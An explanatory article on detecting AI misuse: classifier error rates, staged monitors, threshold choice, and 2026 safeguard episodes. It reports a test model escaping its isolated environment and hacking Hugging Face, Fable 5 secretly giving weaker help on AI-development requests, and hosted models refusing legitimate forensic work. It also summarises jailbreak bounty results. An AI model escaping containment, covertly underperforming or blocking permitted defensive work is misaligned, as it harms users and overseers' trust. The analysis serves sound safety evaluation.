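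Anyone who knows both error rates can calculate precision for a given base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends calculating it for a range of plausible base rates, because operators rarely know the true one. It also recommends using benign cases that reflect the service's own traffic.

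## How much does checking in stages help?

For half of its flags to be correct, the made-up classifier would have to raise only about 90 false alarms instead of 4,910. A larger classifier might come closer to that, but running it on all 10 million exchanges would be expensive. Developers often use two stages instead. A cheap first test checks every exchange and escalates only the suspicious ones to a more expensive second test.

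### The arithmetic of two stages

Suppose the made-up classifier is two classifiers run in sequence. The first passes 5.5% of traffic to the second, including 99 of the 100 attacks. The second flags 5,000 of those exchanges, including 90 attacks.

| | Exchanges | Attacks among them | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 10,000,000 | 100 | 0.001% |
| After the first stage | 550,000 | 99 | 0.018% |
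| After the second stage | 5,000 | 90 | 1.8% |

The share of attacks rises 18-fold at the first stage and 100-fold at the second. The first stage escalates 99% of attacks and 5.5% of benign exchanges, a likelihood ratio of 18. Of the exchanges that reach it, the second stage flags 90.9% of attacks and 0.89% of benign ones, a ratio of about 102. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the two ratios multiply, which gives the whole system's ratio of 1,833.

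Refusing 550,000 exchanges would ruin the service, but escalating them delays users only briefly, if at all, so the first stage can use a low threshold. If the second test costs 100 times as much per exchange as the first, the two stages together cost 6.5% as much as running the second test on everything.

Detection rates multiply too, because an attack has to trigger both stages before the system acts. Here 99% × 90.9% gives 90%. The second stage can't catch an attack that the first one missed, and each further stage that must also flag the attack lowers the overall detection rate. Three stages that each catch 95% of the attacks reaching them catch only 86% overall.

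Staging also helps an operator search for missed attacks. Nine of the ten are among the 545,000 exchanges that the first stage escalated and the second cleared, a rate of about 1 in 61,000. The tenth is in the other 9.45 million.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

Suppose the second stage, run alone on all traffic, would flag 0.89% of benign exchanges, or about 89,000. If its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first stage, only 5.5% of those exchanges reach it, which leaves the 4,910 false alarms of the example. But if both stages wrongly flag the same toxicology questions, the first stage escalates all 89,000, so it saves computing power but prevents no false alarms. The predictive value is then 0.1% instead of 1.8%.

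A developer can also let either of two classifiers block an exchange on its own. The table shows the results when each classifier catches 90 of the 100 attacks and raises 5,000 false alarms.

| Rule | Unrelated mistakes | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both must flag | 81 attacks, 2 or 3 false alarms | 90 attacks, 5,000 false alarms |
| Either may block | 99 attacks, about 10,000 false alarms | 90 attacks, 5,000 false alarms |

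If the mistakes are identical, the second classifier adds nothing under either rule. Real pairs fall somewhere in between.

In Anthropic's first system, a classifier on the prompt and another on the reply could each block an exchange. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) replayed a sample of prompts from a red-teaming program. About 14% succeeded against a model with only its own safety training, 2% with the prompt classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The reply classifier therefore stopped three-quarters of the attacks that had passed the prompt classifier. But this prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which is too much for any service to accept.

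The model's own refusals are another layer of protection, and they can fail even when the classifiers work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested variants of OpenAI's model for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With the biology classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test.

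OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together. This probably helps, but systems that learn from similar examples can still miss the same cases.

### Anthropic's probe and second classifier

The system that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026 uses a linear probe as its first stage. As a language model processes and generates text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each number from every layer by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total suggests harmful content. The probe averages its score over neighboring tokens (words or pieces of words) so that a high score on a single token doesn't trigger it.

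The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses activations the model has already computed. The researchers estimate that a probe on the largest Gemma 3 model, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier the size of a much smaller Gemma model needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier that Anthropic built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. The system then combines both scores:

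final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

These are raw scores (logits), which can be negative. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25 because the classifier's negative score narrowly outweighs the probe's positive one. A strong enough score from either one can still determine the result, so this is looser than requiring both to flag. However, the classifier doesn't check exchanges that score below the probe's threshold, so an attack that evades the probe gets through.

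The researchers combined the scores because the two methods tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, the probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less on how to rank attacks than two ordinary classifiers did, and combining them let fewer attacks through than using either one alone. The researchers chose each pair's weights on the same data they used for the comparison, which makes the combinations look better than they are, although equal weights did nearly as well. The probe also flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did, which is a good reason to let it escalate exchanges but not refuse them by itself.

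The system's 0.05% flag rate comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, in which it scored real traffic without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges it checked. The paper doesn't report how many of the flags were real attacks, so the predictive value is unknown.

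The paper compares four systems. It records a "high-risk vulnerability" when an attack gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Computing cost | Vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 red-team queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation (separate prompt and reply classifiers) | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
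| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two language-model stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then combined score | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Checking in stages accounts for only part of the savings in compute. The system with two language-model stages used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but a more efficient second-stage classifier accounted for a threefold reduction on its own, leaving a factor of about 1.8 for everything else. The first stage used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second, but it ran on all traffic and so used about 77% of the system's total. Replacing it with a probe removed nearly all of that compute and cut the share of traffic sent to the second stage from about 10% to 5.5%, which together explain the next eightfold reduction. According to Anthropic, the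 final system uses roughly 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The discovery rates are weaker evidence, because one lucky red-teamer could change them a lot. At the last generation's rate, red-teamers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding at most one. At the rate for two language-model stages, that chance is 48%. The results therefore give some reason to think that the final system is harder to break than the last generation, but hardly any to rank it above the system with two language-model stages.

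The conditions also changed between tests. For the two staged systems, Anthropic raised the top reward, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with their grading criteria. These changes probably helped the attackers, so the counts probably understate how well the staged systems did. However, experts working outside the bounty program, with automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks for the system with two language-model stages.

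### Did refusals fall from 0.38% or from 0.073%?

Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the original system, which Anthropic calls an 87% drop. But the table in Cunningham and colleagues' paper lists 0.073% for the previous-generation system, and from that baseline the drop is about 32%. The final system also refuses more traffic than either of the two systems in between.

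Neither paper explains the gap between 0.38% and 0.073%, but the two measurements differ in several ways.

| | 0.38% | 0.073% |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | increase in refusals over an unguarded model | share of queries refused |
| Sample | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | first week of production traffic |
| Harm covered | chemical weapons | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
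| Limit used to set the threshold | up to 0.5% more false positives on multi-turn WildChat conversations, and up to 5% on single-turn ones | 0.1% refused on WildChat |

The looser thresholds are probably the main reason for the difference. Chance is unlikely to explain it, since 0.38% of 5,000 conversations is 19, and a rate of 0.073% would produce about 4. Counting conversations rather than queries may also matter. If an average conversation contained five queries and flags were independent, refusing 0.073% of queries would affect about 0.36% of conversations, which would account for almost the whole difference.

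The range of harms covered should have had the opposite effect. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to the wider set of weapons, it refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. Designs with separate prompt and reply classifiers have refused between 0.073% and 44% of traffic, depending on the version, the rules and the thresholds. A fall in refusals between two papers is weak evidence of a better design unless the thresholds are comparable.

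### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's misuse monitor also has two tiers, but the first mainly checks a conversation's topic. A fast classifier flags content related to biology and chemistry or to cybersecurity. A language model trained to reason about safety rules then classifies the response using a written taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk. On GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, a classifier also reads the model's activations in some higher-risk uses. If it flags a reply, the system pauses the reply while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful.

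A topic filter has an easier job than a detector of harmful intent, but being escalated by one is much weaker evidence about a user's intent. If 1% of harmless traffic concerns biology, a perfect topic filter escalates all of it, along with every undisguised attack. Attacks can then be at most about 100 times as common among escalated exchanges as in all traffic, and the second tier has the harder task of distinguishing a vaccine researcher from a would-be poisoner. The second tier also restricts responses that many innocent scientists might want, such as help with troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment.

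OpenAI tests the two tiers together on examples that experts have checked. The examples include borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that its investigators want the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behavior not yet seen in production. Because the examples are curated, OpenAI can use the results to compare versions of the monitor but not to estimate its error rates on live traffic.

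SecureBio's earlier tests, which OpenAI reports in the GPT-6 Astra system card, give error rates for the model and its safeguards together.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, of requests it should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Refused, of benign requests | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| Likelihood ratio | 66 | 18 |

Astra stops more harmful requests, but its refusals are weaker evidence that a request was harmful. These figures come from a test set, and an answer with no real substance counts as a refusal.

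### Reviewers as the last stage

Human reviewers can consider context that a classifier misses, but their time is limited. Suppose they can read 500 of the made-up service's 5,000 flags. A random 500 would include about 9 attacks, whereas the 500 highest-scoring flags in the earlier example included 60. If reviewers read the highest-scoring 500, recognize 90% of the attacks, and wrongly confirm 2% of the benign exchanges, they confirm 54 of the original 100 attacks and about 9 benign exchanges. The predictive value rises to 86%, but 46 attacks remain unconfirmed.

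Lowering the classifier's threshold wouldn't help these reviewers, because the new flags would have lower scores than the old ones and would go to the back of the queue. The new flags could still help if the classifier blocks automatically, since a block doesn't have to wait for a person.

Any shortfall in review capacity also accumulates. If 5,000 flags arrive each day and reviewers clear 4,000, the backlog after 30 days is 30,000 flags, or more than a week's work. An operator can add reviewers or put another automated stage in front of them. OpenAI takes the second approach. Accounts that reach certain risk thresholds may go through a deeper automated review and, in some cases, a manual one.

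### Repeated attempts and an account's history

A 90% detection rate offers much less protection when an attacker can try again. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. For its multi-turn jailbreak tests, OpenAI therefore reports how often a model avoids giving unsafe help in all of *n* attempts, though it runs these tests without the model's production safeguards.

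But those ten attempts also produce nine flags on average. An operator can limit the attacker's attempts by blocking an account after a set number of flags. The table compares an attacker who keeps trying with a harmless user who sends 1,000 requests a month, where each request has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm.

| Flags before the operator stops the account | Chance that an attack gets through first | Chance of stopping the harmless user within a month |
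|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 39% |
| 2 | 19% | 9% |
| 3 | 27% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.02% |

Waiting for a third flag spares nearly all heavy users and gives the attacker only about a one-in-four chance of success. How much that chance matters depends on the harm. A hacker may need only one working exploit. For biological weapons, OpenAI expects that an attacker would need repeated help across many steps, so it worries less about a single response that slips past one layer. Someone who needed ten separate answers from the made-up service would make 100 attempts on average and collect 90 flags.

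The table assumes that flags are independent, which is least true of the users who most need protection. A toxicologist whose harmless questions each have a 5% chance of a flag would collect about 50 flags in 1,000 requests, far more than the attacker with ten attempts. These flags all come from the subject of the toxicologist's work, so counting them as 50 separate pieces of evidence would make an innocent person look certainly guilty. An operator should give much more weight to flags that arise for different reasons, or to signs that a user is rewording a blocked request until it gets through.

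An attacker's attempts aren't independent either. If a method always fails, repeating it ten times is no better than trying it once. An attacker who learns from each block, however, may do better than the figures in the table. Attackers can also spread ten attempts over ten accounts, so that no account has more than one flag.

Even within one account, the operator may be unable to tell who sent which request. If a business shares the account among its customers, blocking it would cut off all of them. OpenAI lets such businesses attach an identifier for each end user, so that it can act against one person instead of the whole business. Some requests have no lasting conversation identifier. OpenAI's separate monitor for the model's own misbehavior still checks these requests, but it can't link them into one history.

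## What does each error cost, and where should the threshold lie?

An operator who lowers a threshold stops more attacks and interrupts more harmless users. Whether that trade is worth making depends on how much damage each error does, as well as on the error rates. Doctors face the same choice when they decide how likely a cancer must be before they operate. The rule they use requires only one extra number, the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one miss.

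### The break-even probability

Suppose an exchange has a probability *p* of being an attack. Let *A* be the cost of blocking it if it is benign, and *M* the harm that blocking it would prevent if it is an attack. The expected cost of blocking is (1 − *p*) × *A*, and the expected cost of letting it through is *p* × *M*. Blocking is cheaper when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *A*, that is, when

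*p* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *M*).

*Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives a medical example. If missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary invasive procedure, a patient should have the procedure only if the risk of cancer is above 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%.

Blocking all 5,000 of the made-up classifier's flags prevents 90 × *M* of harm and causes 4,910 × *A*, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 55 times as bad as a false alarm (4,910 ÷ 90). At that ratio, the break-even probability is 1.8%, equal to the classifier's positive predictive value. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even probability is only 0.1%, and the classifier is well worth running even though 98% of its flags are wrong.

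Medical studies usually work with much higher probabilities. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* reports results for heart patients at several thresholds, the lowest being 5%. At that threshold, one missed patient counts as much as 19 false alarms.

### The exchanges just above the threshold

The figure of 55 comes from comparing blocking every flag with blocking none. An operator choosing a threshold must instead decide whether to block the exchanges that only just cross it. The table divides the 5,000 flags by score, again assuming that the 500 highest-scoring flags contain 60 attacks.

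| Flags, by score | Attacks | False alarms | False alarms per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 500 | 60 | 440 | 7 |
| Next 3,500 | 28 | 3,472 | 124 |
| Lowest 1,000 | 2 | 998 | 499 |

If one miss does as much harm as 100 false alarms, blocking all 5,000 flagged items is better than blocking none, but blocking only the 500 with the highest scores is better still. Blocking those 500 prevents harm equal to 6,000 false alarms and causes 440, a net gain of 5,560. Blocking the other 4,500 prevents harm equal to 3,000 false alarms and causes 4,470, a net loss of 1,470. The operator should raise the threshold, even though blocking a flagged item does more good than harm on average.

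If a miss does as much harm as 20,000 false alarms, the threshold is too high. Suppose nine of the ten missed attacks are among the 95,000 exchanges that scored just below it. Blocking those exchanges would cause about 10,600 false alarms for each attack stopped, which together do less harm than one miss. The operator should then block 100,000 exchanges instead of 5,000.

The same test works with error rates. With *b* as the base rate, lowering the threshold a little is worth doing when

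rise in detection rate ÷ rise in FPR > ((1 − *b*) ÷ *b*) × (*A* ÷ *M*).

If one exchange in 100,000 is an attack and a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, flagging more exchanges is worthwhile only if it raises the detection rate by at least about 1,000 times as much as the false positive rate. The 1,000 lowest-scoring flags raise the detection rate by 2 percentage points and the false positive rate by 0.01 points, a ratio of only 200. If attacks became ten times rarer, the required ratio would rise to about 10,000, so the operator should raise the threshold even if the classifier and the relative harm of the two errors stayed the same.

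Anthropic's researchers fixed the share of ordinary conversations that a classifier may refuse. A developer who does this doesn't have to state how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but the choice still implies a ratio. An operator who knowingly blocks the 1,000 lowest-scoring flags treats a miss as at least 499 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin turned the rule into a score called net benefit in 2006, as part of a method named decision curve analysis. If *n* is the number of cases and *p*ₜ the break-even probability,

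net benefit = true positives ÷ *n* − (false positives ÷ *n*) × *p*ₜ ÷ (1 − *p*ₜ).

The last factor equals *A* ÷ *M*, which converts false alarms into an equivalent number of attacks. The formula subtracts that number from the attacks caught. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces the idea to Peirce, who scored predictions by the profit from each correct alarm and the loss from each false one.

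If one miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the made-up classifier's net benefit is (90 − 4,910 ÷ 100) ÷ 10,000,000, or about 0.000004 per exchange. Over the whole service, that is as good as catching 41 attacks with no false alarms. Blocking only the 500 highest-scoring flags is as good as catching about 56, and blocking nothing has a net benefit of zero. Blocking everything would catch all 100 attacks, but the false alarms would do as much harm as 99,999 misses.

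Net benefit can show which of two models is more useful when AUROC can't. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models for predicting prostate cancer. One ranked patients better, with an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.61, but its probabilities were somewhat inaccurate. A doctor can't tell from either fact which model leads to better decisions.

Operators rarely know *A* or *M*. Medical researchers have the same problem, and deal with it by calculating net benefit over a range of break-even probabilities. For a model that predicts bleeding after tonsil surgery, *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* used 5% to 20%, which is above the usual bleeding rate but below the risk at which doing nothing would be unreasonable. An AI company could likewise calculate net benefit treating a miss as 100, 10,000 and a million times as bad as a false alarm.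 If one classifier had the highest net benefit at all three ratios, the company's staff could choose it without agreeing on which ratio is right.

### What a false alarm costs

Most false alarms do users little harm. Someone who asks about a rash and gets an answer from a weaker model may not notice the difference, though a scientist designing a protein probably will. A refusal is usually worse than this fallback, because the user has to reword the request or go elsewhere. A wrongful ban can take away a tool that someone's business depends on.

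Flags also create problems for the operator. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each of the 5,000 flags, the work takes about 417 hours, or 4.6 hours per attack found. Some users leave, and if they move to a model without safeguards, the operator can no longer notice any misuse. Others stay but stop trusting the product with work that the classifier might interrupt.

A few false alarms can account for much of the lost time. If 4,900 of the 4,910 false alarms waste a minute each and the other ten waste an eight-hour day each, those ten make up almost half of the total.

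One such harmful block happened in July 2026, when an OpenAI model under test escaped its isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cisco Talos security researchers reported in *The safety penalty* in August that Hugging Face's main cloud-hosted model had refused to do forensic work for the investigation. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and Cisco Talos said the switch delayed the response.

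According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the refusal happened because analyzing a log of more than 17,000 events meant submitting real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names Claude Opus and Fable as the models that blocked the work. The disclosure doesn't give the length of the delay. With GLM-5.2, the team finished in hours what would usually take days, and no stolen credentials left its machines.

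Cisco Talos calls the burden that such refusals place on defenders, but not on attackers, a "safety penalty". It advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to keep a model whose rules they control. Hugging Face also recommends having such a model ready, but says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The incident is good evidence that a block can come at the worst possible moment. It gives only weak support to Cisco Talos's further claim that attackers choose models that don't refuse, because this attacker was a developer's own test model with its safeguards switched off.

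A later newsletter, Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that*, adds that a refusal can halt an automated investigation until a person steps in. Changing the threshold would probably not have helped Hugging Face much, since its logs contained the kind of content a cyber classifier is built to flag. The classifier needed information about who was asking, which is why some programs give verified defenders wider access.

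### What a miss costs

The cost of a miss is the harm that blocking would have prevented, which may be far less than the harm the attacker intends. Suppose an attack would do $10 million of damage, the model's answer raises its chance of success by 2 percentage points, and half of all blocked attackers would find the same help elsewhere. The miss then costs $10 million × 2% × 50%, or $100,000. If a false alarm costs $10, one miss costs as much as 10,000 false alarms.

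Any of these factors can be close to zero. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, an attacker would have gained almost nothing from this miss.

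It was nevertheless expensive for Anthropic. After the US government learned of the report, it applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone on June 12, and Fable 5 did not return until July 1. A developer that counts only its own losses may therefore block more than the public interest requires, because a scandal harms the developer while false alarms mostly harm its users. It may also block less, if the victims of an attack cannot trace the harm to its model.

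### From a fallback to a police report

An operator usually has several possible responses, each with its own break-even probability. In the hypothetical table below, an attack does 10,000 units of harm, where one unit is the harm done by a fallback on a harmless request.

| Response | Harm prevented if the user is an attacker | Cost if the user is innocent | Better than doing nothing above | Better than the next milder response above |
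|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 5,000 | 1 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Ban | 8,000 | 500 | 6% | 14% |
| Report to police | 9,500 | 20,000 | 68% | 93% |

The last column matters most, because a more severe response is justified only if the extra harm it prevents outweighs the extra harm it does to innocent users. A ban prevents 3,000 more units of harm than a fallback when a flag is correct, and does 499 more units of harm to an innocent user when it is wrong. A ban is therefore justified only when the probability that the flag is correct exceeds 499 ÷ 3,499, or 14%. The made-up classifier's average flag has a 1.8% chance of being correct, which justifies a fallback and nothing stronger. In the earlier example, 86% of the flags that human reviewers confirmed were correct, which would justify a ban but not a police report.

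These thresholds depend on the harm at stake. If lives are in danger and only the police can step in, so that a report would prevent 150,000 more units of harm than a ban, the break-even probability for reporting falls from 93% to about 12%.

OpenAI had to decide whether to tell the police about a ChatGPT user in Canada whose account its automated system had flagged. Staff reviewed and banned the account but did not tell the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning," an OpenAI vice president wrote in a letter to a Canadian minister (O'Leary, 2026). Eight months after the flag, on February 10, 2026, the user, an 18-year-old from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home and then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, DW reports. OpenAI later discovered that the shooter had used a second account.

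The classifier had flagged the account, and the dispute is about the later threshold for calling the police. OpenAI had a reason to set that threshold high. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by Edelson, a law firm that represents plaintiffs, cites OpenAI's statement to a newspaper that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. The same page says that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and that some wanted to contact the police.

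OpenAI has since lowered the threshold, so a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would now report the same account. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for not alerting the police, and the Government of British Columbia (2026) hired lawyers in California to assess its legal options.

OpenAI had to decide whether to report this account without the hindsight that now makes reporting look obviously right. The right threshold depends on how many other accounts looked just as worrying. If there were 500 such accounts in total and one user went on to kill, reporting them all would have led to 499 other police visits for one chance to prevent a massacre. Many people would accept that, but fewer would accept 50,000 visits. O'Leary's letter doesn't give the number of accounts that resembled this one.

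Later figures don't fill the gap. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 but didn't disclose how many led to arrests or charges (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI defended its referrals partly by citing the case of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son. The authorities held him for 54 days. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI passed on the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. Even complete records might not show which referrals were false alarms, because no attack follows either a false alarm or a successful intervention.

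### Fable 5 from June to September 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with very broad blocking, then loosened it in stages, though not steadily. At launch, classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities, and almost every biology question went to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model safely and quickly, and that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback.

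Whether that was a good trade depends on the alternative. According to Anthropic, a narrower biology classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. The broad classifier left biologists little worse off than a delay would have, since they would have been using Opus 4.8 either way, and everyone else got the better model sooner. Biologists would have been much better off with a good narrow classifier at launch, but Anthropic didn't have one yet.

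At launch, Fable 5 also deliberately gave less effective help, without notifying users, when it detected requests related to advanced AI development. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected this safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic disclosed it in the model's 319-page system card, where researchers found it within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the practice "appalling". Anthropic promised to make the safeguard visible, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff".

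The harm from a hidden safeguard is much greater than a rate of 0.03% suggests. Users who know that some answers are secretly worse have reason to doubt every weak answer, including the ones the classifier never touched, whereas users who see a fallback can try another tool.

Fable 5 returned on July 1 after the export controls with a stricter cyber classifier, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, the technique gave attackers nothing special, so the change probably prevented little direct harm. Its main benefit may have been helping to end a suspension that affected every user.

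On August 7, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with one that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. To make the new version, the company rewrote the rules that define harmful content, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Everyday health questions now mostly reach Fable 5, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Fable 5.1 followed in September, and ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard'* reports the company's claim that the new model's cyber safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives. According to Anthropic's system card, those safeguards are still more likely to trigger than the ones on Opus 5.

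| Date | Change | Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | broad classifiers at launch | under 5% | sessions with any fallback |
| June 9 | hidden limits on AI development work | about 0.03% | traffic affected, as an estimate |
| July 1 | stricter cyber classifier | over 99% | blocking of one reported technique |
| August 7 | narrower biology classifier | about 85% | reduction in biology fallbacks |
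| September | Fable 5.1 | 60% | reduction in cyber false positives |

These figures can't be combined because each measures something different. The August change alone would reduce the share of sessions with fallbacks from 5% to 1.6% if biology caused four-fifths of the fallbacks, but only to about 4.2% if it caused one-fifth.

The figures also don't show how many more attacks now get through. A developer can cut false alarms by building a classifier that better separates harmful from harmless requests, or by raising the threshold and accepting more misses. Anthropic says the August classifier is better at telling the two apart, and says it checked that harmful and dual-use research content would "generally trigger" the classifier. Detection rates from before and after the change would show how much of the 85% came from better classification.

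### Can a possible catastrophe justify thousands of false alarms?

Anthropic defended the broad biology classifier by arguing that misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic. Suppose the catastrophe is a pandemic that kills a million people. If each life is valued at $10 million, the pandemic costs $10 trillion. Suppose also that a false alarm costs $10. The amount of traffic the made-up service should block then depends heavily on the chance that a single missed attack leads to the pandemic.

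| Chance that one missed attack causes the pandemic | Expected cost of the miss | Equivalent in false alarms | Exchanges worth blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion | $1,000 | 100 | 500 |
| 1 in 10 million | $1 million | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | 100 million | all 10 million |

Someone who favors broad blocking can point out that even a chance of 1 in 10 million justifies 100,000 false alarms per attack. If the true chance were a hundred times smaller, a miss would still be as bad as 1,000 false alarms, and blocking all 5,000 of the classifier's current flags would still be justified. A developer can also apologize for a bad fallback and fix the classifier in August, but it can't undo a pandemic. It can't wait to learn from experience either, because the first clear evidence that the threshold was too high might be the catastrophe itself.

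There is also some evidence that the danger is real. Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant capabilities unavailable anywhere else, and the company cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. As long as the model is ahead of its competitors, blocking it denies attackers help they can't easily get elsewhere. Even a safeguard that only delays them could give governments and vaccine makers time to prepare.

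The argument against this method starts from the same table. The chance in its first column is a guess, and changing it can change the answer from blocking 500 exchanges to shutting down the service. A method that can justify any policy doesn't help anyone choose between policies. It also gives the most influence to whoever imagines the worst outcome. If the developer makes that estimate in private, outsiders can't tell whether it reflects caution or self-interest. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, made a related complaint that Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behavior.

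Critics can also argue that blocking prevents much less harm than the table assumes. Anthropic itself says that making a model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible. A well-funded attacker can keep trying, and others can download a model instead. Cisco Talos says that state-sponsored groups moved to models they host themselves after developers banned them, and that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning ability. If so, nearly all the blocks affect honest users, and the most dangerous people avoid them.

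Finally, false alarms may also contribute to catastrophes. A classifier that blocks virology also blocks people working on vaccines, and one that blocks exploit code can slow the defense of a hospital or a power grid. An estimate that counts pandemics only as a harm from misses assumes that the model would never have helped to prevent one.

I find the argument for broad blocking convincing when the model offers help that attackers can't get elsewhere and the response is a visible fallback. It is much weaker for routine cyber work that a dozen other models can do. Even very high stakes justify blocking a group of requests only if the group contains attacks that blocking would stop. If the everyday health questions that Anthropic stopped blocking in August contained no attacks, blocking them never prevented anything. It was justified in June because Anthropic didn't yet have a classifier that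 could safely separate those questions from attacks.

Reading traffic can settle part of the disagreement. If a miss is as bad as 100,000 false alarms, blocking a group of requests is a mistake when fewer than one in 100,000 of them is an attack. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 requests from the group and find no attacks to be 95% confident that the rate is that low. This is expensive but possible, especially if a model does the first pass. If a miss is as bad as 100 million false alarms, they would have to read about 300 million requests, so at the highest stakes no realistic audit could show that a block is a mistake.

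Progress there has to come from better estimates of how much harm a miss causes. Researchers could give people a difficult but harmless laboratory task and randomly assign them a guarded frontier model, an unguarded one or the best open-weight model. If people with the unguarded frontier model did no better than those with the open-weight one, blocking would prevent little harm. If they did far better, the argument that attackers can go elsewhere would be much weaker. Researchers could also track the groups that developers have banned to find out how many gave up, how many came back under new accounts and how many switched to other models.

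The harm from false alarms is easier to measure, and measuring it doesn't require agreement about pandemics. Once reviewers have judged a type of flagged request harmless, an operator could randomly send half of those requests to the stronger model and half to the fallback, then compare how many users finish their task, how long they take and whether they come back.

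## Which users bear the false alarms?

An overall false-positive rate is an average, and few users may experience anything close to it. Suppose 0.2% of a service's harmless traffic comes from biologists, and the classifier flags 20% of their exchanges but only 0.01% of everyone else's. The overall rate is

0.2% × 20% + 99.8% × 0.01% ≈ 0.05%,

about the same as on the made-up service. In 10 million exchanges, the classifier wrongly flags 4,000 of the 20,000 that biologists send and 998 of the other 9,980,000. Biologists therefore bear 80% of the false alarms.

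If the biologists gave up and left, the overall false-positive rate would fall to 0.01%. The developer could truthfully report an 80% drop without having changed the classifier.

False alarms also accumulate much faster for biologists. If errors are independent, a user with the average false alarm rate of 0.05% has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm over 2,000 harmless exchanges. For users who aren't biologists, the chance is 18% over the same number of exchanges. For a biologist, it is 67% after five harmless exchanges.

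### Biologists and security staff

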